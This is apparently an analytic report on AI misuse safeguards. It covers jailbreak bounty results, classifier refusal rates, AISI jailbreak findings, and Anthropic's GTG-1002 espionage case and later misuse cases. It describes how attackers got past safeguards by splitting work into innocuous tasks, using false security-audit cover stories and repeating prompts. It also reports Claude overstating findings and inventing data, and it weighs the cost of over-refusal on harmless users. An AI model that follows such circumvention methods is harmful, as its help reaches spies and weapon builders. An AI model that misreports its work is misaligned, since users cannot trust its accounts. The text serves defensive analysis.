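Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that worked on all eight questions. They made 198,000 attempts in that time, nearly two a minute, so the result already includes repetition. The single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Together, the three newer systems received 59% of the queries in the table but had only eight of the 21 vulnerabilities. This is better evidence of progress than any single row, although the questions and the bounty changed along the way and the systems protected different models.

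The final system clearly uses less compute, but the fall in refusals is less impressive than it looks in the paper's main comparison, which sets 0.05% for the final system against 0.38% in the 2025 study. In Cunningham and colleagues' table, the older design has a refusal rate of 0.073%, so most of that difference probably comes from something other than the new architecture. The two systems without a probe refused even less often.

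The 0.05% figure comes from December 2025, when Anthropic ran the final system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If one query in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught 95% of them, about one refusal in five would be correct. Real attempts to get help with weapons of mass destruction are presumably much rarer, in which case nearly all refusals would be mistakes. The rate is per query, so someone who sent 20 harmless queries would have up to a 1% chance of a refusal.

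The 0.05% figure is hard to compare with the false-alarm limits of up to 10% set for research monitors of split requests. Those monitors were tested on harmless conversations that closely resembled attacks, whereas most people on Claude.ai never mention anything like a chemical weapon. Requests from chemists would be a fairer test, and in Cunningham and colleagues' experiments the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

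### What outside testers found

The results of a bounty programme depend on who takes part. No participant found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage system without the probe. But according to a footnote in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The number of hours spent without success is therefore weak evidence about what a few very skilled people could do.

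The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has reached a similar conclusion about the whole industry. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time needed to find one grew about fortyfold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies said it rose from ten minutes to seven hours. That is a big increase for a casual attacker, but a determined expert could still finish in a day.

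Much of the improvement is limited to a few subjects. Davies gave times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. AISI attributes most differences between companies to the effort and resources they put into their defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. So a buyer can't assume that a more capable model will be better protected.

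AISI's hours and Anthropic's aren't directly comparable. AISI did not name the two models. It measured whether a model complied with harmful requests, but did not check that the answers were accurate or that a novice could use them. Anthropic required the answers to contain a certain amount of detail, so a system could fail AISI's test and pass Anthropic's if its jailbroken answers were too vague to help anyone.

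In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software searches for the jailbreaks, hours of human effort are a weaker measure of how hard a system is to break. The number of queries matters more, because each one costs money and gives the provider another chance to notice the attack and close the account.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic deployed them, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. In a May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic described how it plans for failures after release by paying for reports of new jailbreaks, hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets for them, and preparing ways to respond quickly.

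### The system cards of September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, compares the model with Claude Opus 5 in multi-turn tests. Opus 5.5 did better in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about influence operations and those about tracking and surveillance. The two models did about equally well on child safety and mental health. An average over all subjects could have hidden the two declines.

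Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Claude.ai than through the programming interface without a system prompt, in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Claude.ai adds safety instructions to every conversation, while a business that builds its assistant through the interface has to write its own.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes attackers that read the model's answers and adjust their strategy over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attack the budget allows. Astra did better than OpenAI's earlier models, even though these attackers differed from the ones OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public version, so the results measure the model's own refusals. Anthropic's bounty programmes tested its model and classifiers together,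 so comparing the two sets of results can't show which company's product is safer.

OpenAI also tested conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. In some of these tests, the model had access to "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. This is a stateful defence in a commercial product. Astra can also refuse a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. In the shop, the assistant might stop discussing the code with one suspicious customer but continue to answer everyone else. A customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and might never find out why.

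Anthropic has other ways to make false alarms less disruptive to users. Opus 5.5 passes most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, and a separate classifier checks a coding agent's actions before they run, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). A user whose innocent request is passed to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer, though perhaps a weaker one. Security professionals and biology organisations can apply for fewer restrictions.

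False alarms remain a problem in these subjects. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while it works on reducing false alarms. It reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5's classifiers triggered 85% less often than those of Claude Fable 5, a more heavily guarded model. On one benchmark, the share of tasks that triggered them fell from 42% to 5%. The rate fell partly because Anthropic began to allow some security work that it had previously blocked. An operator can reduce false alarms by forbidding less, so a lower rate doesn't prove that a classifier has become more accurate.

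### What the classifiers leave to the model

The two studies cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has since extended the approach to cybersecurity, where NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, describes the same arrangement of a probe followed by a classifier. According to Help Net Security, Opus 5.5's safeguards cover cybersecurity, biology and attempts to copy the model. Protection against most other kinds of misuse depends more on refusal training. These include surveillance and influence operations, the two subjects where Opus 5.5 did worse over several turns.

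The classifiers are designed to allow much of the material even within the subjects they cover. The rules permit school chemistry, for example, because blocking it would mean refusing questions from students and teachers. An exchange classifier can detect when a conversation moves from permitted facts to a forbidden purpose, but it can't connect facts requested in separate chats.

The shop's staff code isn't among the dangerous subjects, so only the model's own training and any safeguards the shop has added protect it from a customer who asks fourteen yes-or-no questions. The shop could copy the method by writing a short list of rules, having a model generate example conversations and training a small classifier on them. The examples would need to include whole conversations in which individually harmless answers together reveal the code, since a classifier trained only on single questions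 and answers would be unlikely to flag a "yes".

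## A real case: the espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for having Claude write and run software. It concluded that a hacking group was using the tool to spy on companies and governments. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state with high confidence, but did not publish the evidence for that attribution.

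The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimates that the model did 80–90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets. According to a shorter summary that Anthropic published under the same title, they also made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

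Anthropic says the operators split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own and hid the wider purpose from the model. They also claimed to work for a cybersecurity firm running defensive tests.

The operators combined Socratic questioning with a lie, so the case is not a clean test of the questioning. Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that they are auditing the security of the staff code, and then asks the fourteen yes-or-no questions. If the assistant answers, the shop can't tell whether it did so because of the small steps or the audit story. Anthropic's two accounts also differ in emphasis, with the full report calling the role-play "the key" and the summary putting the division into small tasks first.

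The lie probably helped with at least some of the work. Anthropic says the model sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which is hard to pass off as harmless even as a separate task. Real security testers send similar requests, so the lie might also have led a conversation-level monitor to allow the whole series.

### What gave the campaign away

Anthropic says that the "sustained nature" of the attack eventually triggered detection, and doesn't credit any single message. This fits the argument for monitors that gather evidence over time, but "sustained" could refer to the number of requests, the hours of activity or the repetition of similar work against different targets. Anthropic doesn't say which of these led to the detection, whether software or a person noticed first, or how long the campaign had been running.

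The speed of requests is one possible warning sign. At its peak, the group's software sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the requests were automated, not as the reason it became suspicious. Speed alone would be a poor warning sign, because any company running coding agents can send requests just as fast.

Anthropic first published a much higher rate, thousands of requests per second, and corrected it the next day. Thousands per second would stand out to a defender on almost any service, while a few per second, divided among several accounts, could come from a busy software team.

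During its ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It has not said how many accounts there were, how it linked them, or whether the group broke into any organisation during those ten days. Closing the first account immediately may warn operators who have others, but the attack can continue if investigators wait until they have found them all.

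Anthropic detected the campaign too late to protect the organisations that the group broke into. If "a handful" means about five, that is roughly one target in six. Anthropic can't take credit for protecting all the others, because some of those attempts may have failed due to the targets' own defences or the model's mistakes. Anthropic says Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work. The operators had to check its results, which would have slowed them down.

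### Which checks did the tasks pass?

The published accounts don't answer this question. They show that refusal training failed, since Anthropic says it had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour. They give much less detail about the filters around the model. The Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic had described by then did not cover hacking. The company improved its "cyber-focused classifiers" after the campaign, so it presumably had some before.

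Those classifiers may have missed the split-up tasks, or they may have flagged some of them without anyone acting on the flags quickly. Fixing the first problem would require giving the classifiers more context or better training, while fixing the second would require fewer false alarms or more reviewers.

Anthropic also gives no count of refusals, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the group relied on scattershot prompting. The group made thousands of requests, so repetition could have helped it a great deal.

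The number of false alarms is unknown too. A security test for a paying client also involves sustained activity and similar tools, and the tester may give the same explanation of its purpose. To judge whether Anthropic could have raised the alarm sooner, an outsider would need to know how many honest testers the same signal flagged, and how many more a lower threshold would have flagged.

After the campaign, Anthropic said it was building early-detection systems for autonomous attacks and developing new ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts. It published no test results for either.

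### The doubts of outside researchers

Many security researchers were unconvinced, partly because Anthropic had published little that they could check. Reports of this kind often include indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher quoted in Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, criticised the report for including none. He also thought existing defences would probably detect the freely available tools the group used. Others called the report "made up".

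Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. An SC Media column written within a day of the report's publication noted that disclosures of state espionage usually come with government involvement, statements from victims and independent analysis. Anthropic said it had contacted the authorities and the affected organisations, but its report includes no statements from them.

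Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some researchers suspected it was marketing meant to make AI look more capable than it is. Anthropic's report ends by advising security teams to use AI for defence, which Anthropic sells. But Anthropic also admits that a spying operation got past its safeguards, and a company gains little by inventing that. The claim that Claude was misused is therefore easier to believe than the claims about how much it did by itself.

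The other main dispute was over those claims about autonomy. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) objects that the actual role of AI in the attacks was unclear. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* adds that a few successes among dozens of targets are weak evidence of a dangerous new capability.

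The two sides may disagree partly because they count different things. Anthropic based its 80–90% figure on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. In one of its examples, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. The person therefore accounted for at most 14% of the time. But that person also decided whether the attack would go ahead, so a critic could accept Anthropic's figure and still deny that the campaign was largely autonomous.

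Whether software or people wrote the split-up tasks, safety checks would have needed to detect them. But if people wrote more of them than Anthropic believes, the requests would have come more slowly and looked more like ordinary use.

When Anthropic corrected the request speed, it did not answer the critics, because it added no logs or indicators. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) returns to the case and uses a standard catalogue of hacking techniques to compare attackers. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as attackers the company rated medium risk, but it received the maximum risk score of 100 because it had the model carry out many stages of an attack with little human input. The score explains why Anthropic considers the case serious, but the company calculated it from its own unpublished records, so it can't settle the dispute.

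Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, released in September 2026, includes indicators of compromise for several other operations. Microsoft had independently described the methods of one of them two months earlier. Outsiders can therefore check parts of these newer cases in a way they couldn't check GTG-1002.

### Is the case typical?

GTG-1002 gave the model an unusually large share of the work for its time. The risk-score study covered 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used Claude to prepare for attacks, for instance by writing malicious software. Only 6.5% had used it to move deeper into a network after breaking in. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals.

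The study doesn't count how many of the 832 accounts split up their work. The September report describes several users who did, including an Iranian who developed malicious software through free accounts registered to 16 apparently separate organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten requests that were openly malicious. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions.

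Kothamasu and colleagues found the same pattern in tests, where agents refused far fewer harmful tasks when they received them in parts. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the Iranian user's divided work, so the size of the drop in real use is unknown. A record kept separately for each of the 16 organisations would also have been weaker evidence, because it would have shown only part of the work.

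A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no session revealed the full purpose. The safeguards blocked many requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic then banned the accounts. It has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but the group had already built simulation software that doesn't need Claude, so the ban could not undo all the help the group had received.

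In another case, Claude declined to produce a surveillance report for a user whom Anthropic linked to Chinese security bodies. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for state control. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts this took or whether the user changed the wording, so the case shows only that the refusal didn't stop the user from getting help later. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

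These cases suggest that GTG-1002 was typical in how its operators got past the safeguards, though unusual in scale. But Anthropic warns that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. All of them also come from Anthropic, which was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, according to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*.

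Threat reports are also limited as evidence about detection because they include only people who were caught. Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and staff investigations, so accounts that escaped both are missing from the study. If the shop bans five customers for trying to get its code, it may have caught five out of five or five out of fifty. Its list of bans would be the same either way, so neither the shop nor Anthropic can calculate recall from such a list.

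#### How Anthropic found the later cases

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 through a pattern of use, but a single blocked request can also start an investigation. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but investigators looked further because of the subject and a link to a military institute. They found a service that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. This is a reason for operators to keep records of blocked requests and have someone follow up the most serious ones.

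Some leads came from outside Anthropic. A group of investigators tipped it off about a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI shared information about a user who had returned to OpenAI's service, which led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Such tips can partly make up for companies having no records of what people ask their competitors' models.

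Bans often had only a temporary effect. After Anthropic closed the accounts behind the service for researchers, its operator regained access within days. The service also used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Closing the accounts still delayed the operator and gave Anthropic more information.

Other attackers did not use their own accounts. One campaign against European political organisations ran for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. The attacker's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners, so a record kept for each account would have combined a customer's history with the attacker's. A provider that closes the account because of such a record also cuts off the customer whose key was stolen.
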